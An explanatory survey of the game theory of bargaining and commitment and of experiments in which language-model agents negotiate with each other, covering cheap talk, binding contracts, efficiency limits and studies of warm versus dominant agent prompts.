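# Language models in negotiation and institution-building between AI agents: the evidence so far

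## What AI agents have to agree on, and how success is measured

An LLM agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) with a goal, a memory and the ability to send messages or act on someone's behalf. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues note in *The Coasean Singularity?* that such agents already shop and negotiate for people, though imperfectly. When both sides of a deal use agents, the agents have to find terms that both principals can accept, and each principal then needs the other side to keep to those terms. Researchers study how much a command of language helps with either task.

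### A sale and a dilemma

Suppose one agent represents a buyer who would pay at most $60 for a used bicycle, and another represents a seller who would accept no less than $40. These limits are the parties' reservation values, the worst terms each would accept. Neither agent knows the other's limit. Any price from $40 to $60 leaves both the buyer and seller at least as well off as no sale, and the total gain from trading, called the surplus, is $60 minus $40, or $20.

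The price determines how the buyer and seller split that $20. At $50 each side gains $10. At $55 the seller gains $15 and the buyer $5, so the seller's share of the surplus is 75%. Efficiency, the share of the available surplus that the parties realise, is 100% in both cases, because the bicycle goes to the person who values it more. If the talks fail, efficiency is zero. Going from no sale to a sale at $50 is a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one party is better off and none is worse off. Going from $50 to $55 is not, because it leaves the buyer $5 worse off.

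Game theorists call a situation like this a mixed-motive game because the parties' interests partly coincide (both want a sale) and partly conflict (each wants a better price). In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) place such games in the broad middle of a range from pure common interest to pure conflict. The parties have nothing to cooperate about only at the pure-conflict end, where one side's gain is always the other's loss.

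After agreeing on $50, the buyer still has to send the money and the seller still has to ship the bicycle. If they do so at the same time, and neither can see what the other is doing, each is tempted to keep what it has and wait for the other to deliver. This second problem is a social dilemma, a mixed-motive game in which each party gains by defecting, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. The best-known version is the prisoner's dilemma. In the table below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

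| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A gets one more point by defecting in either case, and the same is true for B. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual cooperation would nevertheless be a Pareto improvement on it.

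### Talk, promises and rules

Several tools might help the two agents, and they differ in how much they change the numbers above.

Cheap talk consists of messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff, bind nobody and cannot be verified. "My client won't go below $55" is cheap talk when the seller's true limit is $40. "I will cooperate" is also cheap talk in the dilemma. The sender wants the other side to believe it whether or not it is true, which is why, in game theory, such messages can have only a limited effect.

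A commitment is a promise that the promiser cannot break, or loses by breaking. A formal offer is a small commitment. If the rules of a marketplace oblige the seller to honour an offer of $50 once the buyer accepts, the seller has given up the freedom to ask for more. In the prisoner's dilemma, the effect of a commitment depends heavily on whether it is conditional. If A commits to cooperate whatever B does, B defects and gets 3. If A commits to cooperate if and only if B does, B gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Dafoe and colleagues make this point about the dilemma in general, and add that conditional commitments are usually harder to construct because they tie the promiser to a more complicated pattern of behaviour.

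A contract is a recorded agreement that sets obligations or payments conditional on what the parties do. For the bicycle, it might set a price of $50 on delivery, less $5 for each day of delay. For the dilemma, it might set a fine for defecting. Any fine above one point makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other side does, provided somebody collects it. With a fine of 1.5, defecting against a cooperator yields 1.5, less than the 2 from cooperating, and defecting against a defector yields −0.5, less than the 0 from cooperating.

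An institution is a set of shared rules, with some means of applying them, that changes what agents know, what they may do or what they gain. Examples include a marketplace that holds the buyer's money until the bicycle arrives and a public record of who failed to deliver last time. Some institutions include a mediator, a third party that proposes terms (say, $50) or, in the game-theoretic sense, acts for those who delegate to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second kind of mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for the one who delegates if only one does, so that neither player gains by being the only one to stay out.

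### From fixed offers to open-ended language

Software that negotiates is much older than language models. *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf*, by Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, dates interest in it to the early 1980s. In 1998, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings published a standard technique called negotiation decision functions. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes these as concession strategies that use a deadline and the counterpart's behaviour to set the next offer. In the simplest case, a seller's program that opens at $70, won't go below $40 and must finish in ten steps could lower its price by $3 a step, without using any language.

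Jennings, Faratin and colleagues (2001), in *Automated Negotiation*, sorted such systems by how far the parties can change the terms of an offer. In the simplest systems, an agent can only accept or reject an offer. In more flexible ones, it can propose different values for the same issues, such as another price or delivery date. In the most flexible, it can also add or remove issues, as when a car salesman includes a year's free insurance. They also observed that most models of the time exchanged proposals without reasons. An agent that could only reject an offer could not explain why, so the other side had to guess what to propose next. A smaller line of research, which they called argumentation-based negotiation, tried to let agents support their proposals with threats, rewards and appeals.

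The field's main contest, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, has run yearly since 2010 and uses the fixed format. According to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025), each contest problem has a set list of issues, discrete values that each issue may take, and preferences for each side that stay private and do not change during the talks. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the 2025 main league, one agent made an opening offer and the other accepted, countered or walked away, turn by turn. A second league simulated a supply chain in which factories bought materials and sold goods under contracts, with penalties for failing to deliver. Agents can thus face binding agreements and sanctions for breach without exchanging any natural language. The organisers expected to explore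 language models in a 2026 league in which agents negotiate with people.

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of language in automated negotiation to "Deal or No Deal", a 2017 task in which neural networks learned to divide items through dialogue without seeing each other's valuations. A later system, trained on bargaining over items in classified advertisements, chose its moves separately from its wording so that researchers could inspect its strategy. Each system was built for only one kind of deal.

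A general-purpose language model can negotiate without a list of issues set in advance. An agent selling a bicycle can offer to include a lock, keep the bicycle until Saturday, or refund $10 if the gears slip, and the buyer's agent can respond to each offer even if no designer listed gears as an issue. The same ability lets a group of agents draft a rule for dividing something they share and argue about its wording. An agent can also ask its own principal questions in ordinary language.

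Jennings and colleagues had already raised the problem of finding out what the principal wants, and sixteen years later Baarslag and colleagues judged it still mostly unaddressed. Because users tire of questions, they proposed that an agent ask during the negotiation itself, and only when the answer is likely to be worth the bother. Language makes asking easier because, as Shahidi and colleagues point out, any statement can now serve as input, whereas older recommendation systems required a fixed format. But they also warn that people cannot spell out all their preferences, and that the agent may misread the ones they do. These problems grow with the number of things a person cares about. Someone selling a house cares mostly about price and speed, while a buyer may care about schools, commuting time, layout and a dozen other features. An agent can therefore make a deal that is excellent by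 the figures in its instructions but poor for the person it serves.

Free conversation also makes it harder to tell what the agents have agreed. If an agent writes "bikes like this go for about $50", that could be an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, deal with this by giving agents separate commands for messages and binding offers. Agents can say what they like in messages, but the software records a sale only when one accepts the other's formal offer.

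### Four parts of the cooperation problem

Dafoe and colleagues proposed their research agenda in 2020, before LLM agents were in wide use, and it is still a convenient way to organize the topic. It covers how people and machines with separate interests can improve their joint welfare. They treat whether an agent faithfully serves its own principal as a different ("vertical") problem that belongs to AI alignment. They divide the capabilities needed for cooperation into four types and use a small game to show where each one matters.

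- **Understanding** means taking proper account of the consequences of one's actions and of other agents' behaviour, beliefs and preferences. In their example two researchers each choose a topic. One strictly prefers topic C, the other is happy with either topic as long as they work together, and both lose if the second guesses wrongly about the first.
- **Communication** helps when knowing the payoffs is not enough. Two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Both would rather have the stag, but each will go after it only if confident that the other will. Saying "stag" can settle this, because a speaker whom the other believes has every reason to do as announced.
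- **Commitment** is needed when the incentives themselves are at fault. The prisoner's dilemma hides nothing from the players, so better information leaves the temptation to defect where it was.
- **Institutions** supply social structure that the agents cannot supply one by one. They range from conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, through norms backed by informal sanctions, to courts and constitutions.

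Better language skills help most directly with the first two. It is less obvious how much they help with the others, since agents can ignore even a well-drafted contract if nobody enforces it. Much of the experimental work examines this gap between writing a rule and getting agents to follow it.

### What researchers measure

The simplest statistic is the agreement rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal. It means little on its own because some negotiations should fail. If the buyer values the bicycle at $35 and the seller will not go below $40, any price hurts at least one of them. Bergemann and colleagues deliberately included 200 such cases among the 600 listings in their tournament. The other 400 had room for a mutually beneficial price, so agents that always agreed would have an agreement rate of 100% when the correct rate was 67%. The researchers therefore separately count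 how often an agent accepts terms beyond its principal's limit. Measuring only efficiency would miss some of these errors. In the original example, a sale at $65 still creates a surplus of $20, but the buyer's agent has lost its principal $5.

Efficiency is a more informative measure when a deal has several terms. If quick delivery is worth $8 to the buyer and costs the seller $3, including it raises the available surplus from $20 to $25, and a sale without it realises only 80% of that surplus. Adding delivery for an extra $5 would leave the buyer $3 and the seller $2 better off. *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) builds its games from two kinds of issue. Some are distributive, with a fixed amount to divide, like slices of a pizza. Others are compatible, where both sides want the same thing, like extra cheese, and need only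 discover it. In what the paper calls integrative games, the parties rank the issues differently, so both can gain if one gives up slices in return for a thicker crust. An agent that treats every issue as distributive may reach agreement each time and still waste much of the surplus.

Bergemann and colleagues calculate the buyer's share of the surplus as (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*), where *b* and *s* are the buyer's and seller's reservation values and *p* is the price. This share exists only for completed deals, so it can make a stubborn agent look more successful than it is. If the negotiations are of equal size, an agent that takes 75% of the surplus but closes half its negotiations averages 37.5% of what was available, less than the 45% averaged by an agent that takes 50% and closes 90%. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues report payoffs both for agreed deals only and with failed talks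 counted as zero.

What agents do after they reach an agreement needs separate measures. One is compliance, the share of obligations under the agreement that the parties carry out. Agents that promise only what they would have done anyway will comply fully, so compliance is most informative when keeping a promise means giving up some payoff, as cooperating does in the dilemma.

When many agents draw on a shared resource, researchers also track whether the resource survives. For example, five agents might fish a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, where whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 tonnes remain and the stock returns to 100 every time. If each takes 15, only 25 tonnes remain, the stock recovers to 50, and fishing at the same rate empties the lake in the second month. Survival can be a misleading measure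 too, because the stock also survives if nobody fishes or if one agent takes the whole sustainable catch. Researchers therefore need to measure the total catch and how it is distributed as well.

All of these numbers depend on the opponent. In self-play a model negotiates against a copy of itself, and in cross-play against other models. Self-play is inexpensive to run and shows whether a model's habits lead to good joint outcomes when both sides share them. It cannot show which model is the stronger bargainer, because a model that plays both roles equally often against itself necessarily averages 50% of the surplus in completed deals. Davidson and colleagues explain that self-play can also mislead in either direction. A cooperative model may do well with its copy but be exploited by a less generous model, while a model that deadlocks with itself may do well against weaker ones. In cross-play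 they have each model take both sides and both starting positions, so that an advantage from its role or from moving first is not mistaken for skill.

Even cross-play usually involves only two agents. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues argue that a market poses a further test, because the seller may be negotiating with several buyers at once. In their simulated freight market, a matching procedure runs after the bargaining and can discard an agreed deal in favour of a better one, so they record how often an agent ends up with a partner as well as the price it obtained.

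## What game theory says talk can and cannot achieve

For simple cases, game theorists have worked out how much rational parties can gain by talking and how much they can gain only through an enforceable agreement. These results help interpret the measures described above. For example, two agents that realise 84% of the surplus may be bargaining badly or may have reached the theoretical limit, depending on what each knows about the other.

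### When to believe a claim

Cheap talk can carry information even between parties who would lie whenever it benefited them. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain why, using the example of a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. Rayco wants to give her a demanding job if it is high and an undemanding one if it is low. If Sally also prefers the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe what she says. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it even when her ability is low, she will claim high ability either way, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

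Most bargaining falls somewhere between these cases. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a speaker whose interests partly match the listener's reveals, in effect, only a range within which the truth lies. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem stands.)

Suppose a shop knows how many bicycles it wants for next season, and its supplier decides how many to ship. The supplier thinks any number up to 1,000 is equally likely, and would like to ship 100 more than the shop wants. If the supplier believed the shop's figure, it would add 100, so the shop would ask for 100 too few. The supplier would expect this and add another 100, the shop would subtract another 100, and so on, which means no exact figure is credible.

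A vaguer message can be credible. Suppose the shop can say only "under 700" or "over 700". After "under 700", the supplier expects the shop to want 350 on average, so it ships 450. After "over 700", it expects 850 and ships 950. A shop that wants 600 gets 150 too few if it tells the truth and 350 too many if it lies, so it tells the truth. The dividing line has to be at 700 because a shop that wants exactly that amount is off by 250 either way.

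The line comes from a formula in a Columbia University game theory lecture, which assumes that each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred number. With two messages, the line is at 500 plus twice the disagreement, or 500 + 2 × 100 = 700. If the supplier wanted to ship only 50 extra, the shop could credibly distinguish three ranges. If the supplier wanted to ship 250 extra, the line would reach 1,000 and the shop could tell the supplier nothing useful.

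Even when interests match perfectly, theory allows a second outcome in which the listener ignores every message and the speaker, knowing this, talks nonsense. Farrell and Rabin consider this absurd for people who share a language, because listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. A message can still be useless if listeners don't believe it, but they will understand what it says. Agents that write to each other in English also start with a shared language, whereas programs exchanging arbitrary symbols would first have to settle what the symbols mean.

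### When to believe a promise

Agents also talk about what they intend to do. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to such a message. It is self-committing if the speaker would want to follow through once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I'm going to the Italian restaurant", said to a friend who wants to eat together and doesn't mind where, passes both tests. Talk is enough to coordinate the two friends here, because it picks one of several good outcomes and neither then has a reason to deviate.

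The promise "I will cooperate" fails both tests in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs given earlier, A gets two more points if B cooperates, whatever A does (2 instead of 0, or 3 instead of 1), so A would like B to believe the promise even if it is false. If B believes it and cooperates, A gets 3 by breaking the promise and 2 by keeping it, and more or better conversation does not change these payoffs.

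The stag hunt described earlier is a harder case. Suppose each hunter gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, since a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does better by doing the same. Robert Aumann objected in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that the message still doesn't show what the speaker will do. A hunter who plans to catch rabbits would also send it, because he gets 8 rather than 7 if the other hunts stag. If the speaker will hunt stag with probability *p*, the listener's hunting stag yields an average of 9*p* and hunting rabbits yields 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), so the listener should hunt stag only if *p* exceeds 7/8.

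Farrell and Rabin accepted the logic but suspected that talk would help anyway. Charness (2000) tested this in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* with 252 people in Barcelona. In stag-hunt games with payoffs like these, both players reached the better outcome 16% of the time without messages and 86% of the time when one player could first send a written statement of intent. In a prisoner's dilemma under the same rules, senders promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but only 10% of all moves were cooperative. When senders had to choose their move before writing the message, the stag-hunt players reached the better outcome only 38% of the time.

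In *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton found that agreements are fragile when, as Aumann supposed, each player strictly prefers the other to cooperate. According to Charness, their players announced the better action 81% of the time but took it 42% of the time. In their experiment, both players sent messages at the same time. When Charness used the same payoffs but let only one player send a message, pairs reached the better outcome 84% of the time, though he could not rule out that differences between the participant groups explained the gap. The theory therefore makes a firm prediction about the prisoner's dilemma and a much weaker one about the stag hunt, where the result depends on what the players believe about each other.

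### How patience divides a known surplus

In the bicycle example, even if both agents know that the buyer would pay $60 and the seller would accept $40, they still have to divide the $20 between those prices. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed a procedure in which the two sides take turns making offers until one accepts. Each side prefers a deal now to the same deal later. With a discount factor *d* of 0.9, a gain of $10 in the next round is worth $9 now.

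Let *x* be the share of the surplus that the side making an offer can secure. If the other side refuses, it makes the next offer and secures *x* itself, which is worth *dx* today. The proposer therefore has to offer *dx* and can keep the rest:

*x* = 1 − *dx*, so *x* = 1/(1 + *d*)

At *d* = 0.9 the proposer gets 52.6%. A seller who moves first asks for $50.53, and the buyer accepts at once. If both sides are less patient, with *d* = 0.5, the proposer gets two thirds and the price rises to $53.33.

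*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) restates Rubinstein's general formula for parties that differ in patience. A seller who moves first gets (1 − *d*ᵦ)/(1 − *d*ₛ*d*ᵦ) of the surplus, where *d*ᵦ is the buyer's discount factor and *d*ₛ the seller's. If the buyer's is 0.9 and the seller's 0.95, the seller gets 69%, and this small difference in patience adds far more to the seller's share than moving first does.

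Eloquence has no effect in this model. A seller can announce that it will hold out for $58, but the buyer knows how much the seller would lose by waiting and can work out that the seller won't carry out the threat. Shahidi and colleagues point out that models of this kind assume impatience because human time and attention are scarce. An AI agent is limited by computation, so it can start earlier, keep many negotiations going and continue for longer. They imagine an agent that begins bargaining over summer 2027 rentals in January 2026. If the two sides are equally patient, the predicted split approaches half each as their common discount factor approaches 1. But a principal who needs the bicycle by Friday is still impatient, and the other side gains if it finds out.

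### Why private information wastes good deals

Buyers and sellers usually don't know each other's limits. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no voluntary procedure can then capture the whole surplus without an outside subsidy. Their proof covers one buyer and one seller trading one item. Each knows its own value for the item but has only a probability distribution for the other's. The two values are independent, their ranges overlap, and every value within each range is possible. Both sides are risk-neutral, and neither will take part if it expects to lose.

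In the simplest example, a buyer's value *b* and a seller's cost *s* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 (in units of $100, say). Suppose a procedure produced a sale every time *b* exceeded *s*. A buyer with value *b* would get the item with probability *b*, the chance that the seller's cost is lower. A buyer with a slightly higher value could pretend that its value was *b*, pay the same and keep the difference. To prevent this, the procedure has to make the buyer's expected gain grow at the rate *b* as its value rises. If a buyer with value 0 gains nothing, a buyer with value *b* must gain *b*²/2, which averages 1/6 across all buyers. The same argument gives the seller at least 1/6. Keeping both sides honest therefore requires average gains totalling at least 1/3, but the average surplus from trade is only 1/6. An outsider would have to supply the other 1/6, or about $17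 per negotiation.

Without an outsider, the parties have to forgo some sales. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the average gap between *b* and *s* in completed sales must be at least 1/2, whatever the rules. If the parties trade whenever the gap is positive, the average is only 1/3. They can raise it with the least loss of surplus by giving up the sales with the smallest gaps. If they trade only when the gap is at least *k*, the average is (1 + 2*k*)/3, which reaches 1/2 at *k* = 1/4.

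The loss from this rule depends on how likely each gap is. A positive gap of size *g* has probability density 1 − *g*, because small gaps can arise in more ways than large ones.

- Surplus if every worthwhile sale takes place: ∫₀¹ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* = 1/6
- Surplus if sales need a gap of at least 1/4: ∫ from 1/4 to 1 of *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* = 9/64
- Share realised: (9/64) ÷ (1/6) = 27/32, or about 84%

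The parties miss 44% of the worthwhile sales but lose only 16% of the surplus, because the sales they miss would have produced little surplus. Measuring the loss by the agreement rate would make it look much worse than it is.

A simple procedure achieves this maximum. Buyer and seller name prices simultaneously, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In equilibrium, the seller asks for (2/3)*s* + 1/4 and the buyer bids (2/3)*b* + 1/12, where *s* and *b* are the bicycle's value to each of them in hundreds of dollars. A buyer who would pay up to $60 therefore bids $48.33, and a seller who would accept $40 asks for $51.67. They fail to trade, although a sale would have created $20 of value. If the bicycle were worth $70 to the buyer, it would bid $55 and they would trade at $53.33.

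Longer conversation cannot beat the 84% limit in equilibrium. Myerson and Satterthwaite explain that every equilibrium of any bargaining game has an equivalent procedure in which both sides honestly report their values to a referee, who then makes their moves for them. The limit holds for all such procedures, so it also covers conversations of any length and subtlety. A take-it-or-leave-it price of $50 requires no conversation and realises 75% in this example (a quarter of the pairs trade, with an average gap of $50). More generally, McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that a well-chosen fixed price achieves at least half of the surplus when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

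Changing the theorem's premises can restore full efficiency. If every possible buyer values the item above every possible seller's cost, a price between the two ranges always works. Lecture notes from Ohio State University show that the problem also disappears in the uniform example if each side starts out owning half of the item. Neither side then knows whether it will end up buying or selling, so the temptation to overstate its value offsets the temptation to understate it. Garratt and Pycia find in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade is possible if the parties are sufficiently averse to risk. According to earlier work they review, markets also approach full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

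Honesty also changes the result. Farrell and Rabin cite a 1995 experiment by Valley and colleagues in which people who could talk while bargaining realised more of the surplus than the theorem allows. They take this as a sign that some people tell the truth even when they would gain by lying. Language-model agents might also exceed the theorem's limit, either because they are honest or because they fail to exploit what they know. Deng and colleagues say that scores from such agents are not directly comparable with the theorem, because the agents are not perfectly rational and, in the researchers' own test, had no probability distribution for the other side's value.

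### What changes when agreements bind

All the results so far belong to non-cooperative game theory, which starts from the moves open to each player. The scientific background to the 2005 economics Nobel Prize explains that cooperative game theory starts instead from the binding agreements players could make. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, so both defect unless they can make a binding agreement to cooperate.

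Suppose A and B can sign an enforceable contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator an amount *t*. A lone defector then gets 3 − *t* and a lone cooperator gets *t*. If B cooperates, A prefers to cooperate when 2 > 3 − *t*. If B defects, A prefers to cooperate when *t* > 1. Both conditions reduce to *t* > 1. With *t* = 1.5 the game becomes:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
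|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Each side now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. If both cooperate, no money changes hands. Unlike a fine paid to an outsider, the defector's payment also compensates the victim, so cooperating is no longer a risk. But somebody still has to enforce the payment.

Repetition can replace the enforcer. Suppose that after each round the same two agents play again with probability *q*, and that each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. An agent that keeps cooperating expects 2 points per round, or 2/(1 − *q*) in total. An agent that defects gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 3 + *q*/(1 − *q*). Cooperation is at least as good when

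2/(1 − *q*) ≥ 3 + *q*/(1 − *q*), or 2 ≥ 3 − 2*q*, so *q* ≥ 1/2

At *q* = 0.9 an agent expects 20 points from cooperating and 12 from defecting. At *q* = 0.3 it expects about 2.9 from cooperating and 3.4 from defecting, so the threat of retaliation is too weak to make cooperation the better choice. The calculation also assumes that each agent sees what the other did and will recognise the other next time. Shahidi and colleagues warn that one party can create many fake identities, and that AI agents make this harder to detect. An agent that can return under a new name has little to fear from permanent retaliation.

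Contracts are also limited because nobody can foresee everything. Economists call a contract incomplete if it omits a circumstance that later matters or depends on something a court cannot check. Say the bicycle's buyer wants a child seat fitted. The work costs the seller $6 and is worth $10 to this buyer but nothing to anyone else. If the contract doesn't set a price for the work, the two have to bargain after the seller has already spent the $6. An even split of the $10 gives the seller $5, a loss of $1. A seller who foresees this won't fit the seat, and the pair miss out on a net gain of $4. A clause setting a price of $8 in advance solves the problem. Language models could make such clauses cheap to draft, but better drafting cannot settle a dispute over whether the seat is "properly" fitted if no third party can tell.

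Software also allows a kind of commitment that people cannot easily make. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. In the prisoner's dilemma, A can submit a program that cooperates if B's program is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If B submits the same program, both get 2. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither side gains by switching programs, so both cooperate even in a game played only once, with no court to enforce a deal. This particular program's weakness is that it defects even if the other program differs only by a single space.

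LLM agents do not fit the scheme neatly. A principal could publish its agent's instructions, but the same instructions may lead to different behaviour from one run to the next. The other side would also need proof that the agent is using those instructions.

### Where language could still help

These models don't settle which equilibrium the players will reach. Mailath (1998) observes that a game's many equilibria often have very different properties. In the repeated dilemma, for instance, both sides defecting in every round is also an equilibrium. An agent that proposes cooperation and explains how retaliation would sustain it could move the pair to the better equilibrium. But Aumann's objection applies here too, because an agent planning to cheat would make the same proposal.

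Talk is less reliable when the parties prefer different equilibria. If two people want to spend the evening together but one prefers the opera and the other a boxing match, each may announce a favourite and wait for the other to give in. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, showed that in such games even a small conflict rules out complete coordination through cheap talk. Arguing over the choice can use up much of the gain from coordinating, and Farrell and Rabin note that a rigid convention sometimes serves both sides better than a discussion.

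The models also take the subject of the negotiation as given. Rubinstein's parties divide a fixed sum, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's haggle over one item. Agents that can raise new issues, such as quick delivery, could enlarge the surplus, which may benefit them more than any improvement in haggling. But revealing useful information can hurt the agent who has it. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she tells Rayco before it hires her, she gets 2 and Rayco gets 5. If she keeps quiet and Rayco hires her as a manager who picks the task, each gets 3. Telling Rayco would raise the total from 6 to 7, but Sally would get less.

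The Myerson-Satterthwaite model assumes that bargaining costs nothing, and Rubinstein's includes only the cost of delay. In practice, people also spend time and money finding partners, comparing offers, writing contracts and checking that others comply. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that such transaction costs shape how firms and markets are organised. Shahidi and colleagues build on his work to argue that the main economic promise of AI agents is that they could make these costs very low. An agent can request many quotes at once and haggle over purchases too small to justify a person's time. Lower transaction costs would also make some procedures practical that once demanded too much of people, such as matching systems that need each participant to rank thousands of options.

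Some transaction costs remain even when computation costs little. The Ohio State notes count private information as one, and the limit of 84% in the uniform example already assumes that messages cost nothing. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to withhold information when that gets their principals a better price. For some sensitive questions, they suggest that both sides commit their agents in advance to ask every legally permitted question and pass on only the relevant answers. A job applicant, for example, may avoid asking about maternity leave for fear of what the employer will infer. Under such a commitment, the question would reveal nothing about the applicant.

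Making transactions easier can also create problems. Sellers may deliberately make their prices harder for buyers' agents to compare. And when sending a message takes almost no effort, each party may send so many that everyone is worse off. In an earlier draft, Shahidi and colleagues point to the job market, where many firms report receiving several times as many applications as before. They expect platforms to respond by charging for some actions or limiting them, which would bring back some of the difficulty that the agents had removed.

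## Bargaining experiments with two language-model agents

The theory above concerns perfectly rational bargainers. To see how LLM agents compare, researchers have two of them negotiate and then calculate what each side gained.

### The common design

The researcher gives each agent private instructions that state its role, what the possible terms are worth to it and what it gets if the talks fail. The agents then take turns sending messages and offers, usually for a limited number of rounds. If they agree, software reads the final terms and computes each side's payoff from a fixed formula. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a business-school case in which a recruiter and a job candidate have six rounds to settle seven issues. Each agent knows only what the terms are worth to its own side.

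This design lets researchers compare thousands of negotiations on the same scale. But because the researcher supplies the payoffs, the agents never have to find out what their principals want. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), where agents traded books on behalf of the company's employees, each agent had only a five-minute chat to learn its employee's taste. The agent and the employee then agreed on which of two books was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about people, rather than because of how they traded. High scores in bargaining experiments therefore show how well an agent pursues a goal it has been given.

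The software also carries out each deal by awarding the payoffs once both agents accept, so neither side can ship late or refuse to pay. In most of these experiments the agents don't deal with each other again, so an agent that lies or bullies loses nothing afterwards.

Early tests were small. NegotiationArena, a 2024 testing platform, covered four models, according to Zhu and colleagues. In one of its games, an agent proposes how to split $100 with another agent, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. In a published example, the responder mocked an offer of $50 and was then offered $60. Davidson and colleagues published negotiation games involving pizza slices and crusts the same year. Later studies run many more negotiations and compare the results with those of trained people or with a calculated equilibrium.

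### Friendly and ruthless agents

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition to find out which instructions make an agent negotiate well. They recruited 278 people from more than 40 countries, through LinkedIn and negotiation courses, to write prompts telling an agent how to bargain. In each scenario, every agent negotiated twice with every other agent, for a total of 180,098 negotiations across all rounds. According to Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the version published in *PNAS* in 2026 has 182,812 negotiations and 286 entrants.

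In a preliminary round, agents negotiated the price of a used table. The final round had three scenarios: the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The two contracts each covered several issues, which left room for trade-offs. Entrants could practise on a lamp sale and a rental case, but not on the employment contract. The organisers ranked agents by the value they claimed for themselves, the value they created jointly, the impression they left on the other side and the number of turns they needed.

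To compare the prompts, the researchers had GPT-4.5 score each one from 0 to 100 on two traits. Warmth meant friendliness and a sympathetic understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant firm or forceful pursuit of one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both. The researchers then fitted an equation of the form

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error

in which each coefficient shows how the outcome varies with one trait when the other stays the same.

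When the researchers included failed talks, warmer agents did better on nearly every measure. They reached more deals, earned more points in the contract scenarios, claimed more value in the price negotiations and created more joint value. Dominant agents also claimed more value in the price negotiations. But when the researchers counted only completed deals, warmer agents earned fewer points than colder ones, and their advantage in joint value disappeared. They did well overall because they closed deals that other agents lost, like the agent in the earlier example that took 50% of the surplus and closed 90% of its negotiations.

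Looking only at completed deals probably also makes the colder agents seem like better bargainers than they are. If an agent drives away its more stubborn counterparts, it will tend to complete deals with the more yielding ones.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) gives examples of both kinds of prompt. "The Art of the Deal" told its agent to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness. Other agents often walked away, so the agent claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" told its agent to behave like a therapist and build rapport above all, then use what it had learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. That agent did well at reaching deals, creating and claiming value, and leaving the other side satisfied.

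In the transcripts, warmer agents asked more questions, thanked the other side more often and used more positive language, all of which were associated with a higher chance of agreement. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and long conversations more often ended without a deal. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the length may simply reflect unwillingness to compromise.

These correlations come from prompts that people chose to write, and someone who thinks to ask for warmth may also write clearer instructions in other respects. A stricter test would change only the tone of a prompt. The result may also depend on the negotiating model, which the paper's main text does not identify. The satisfaction scores also came from AI agents, although in a separate check they correlated with human ratings at 0.576, accounting for about a third of the variation in those ratings.

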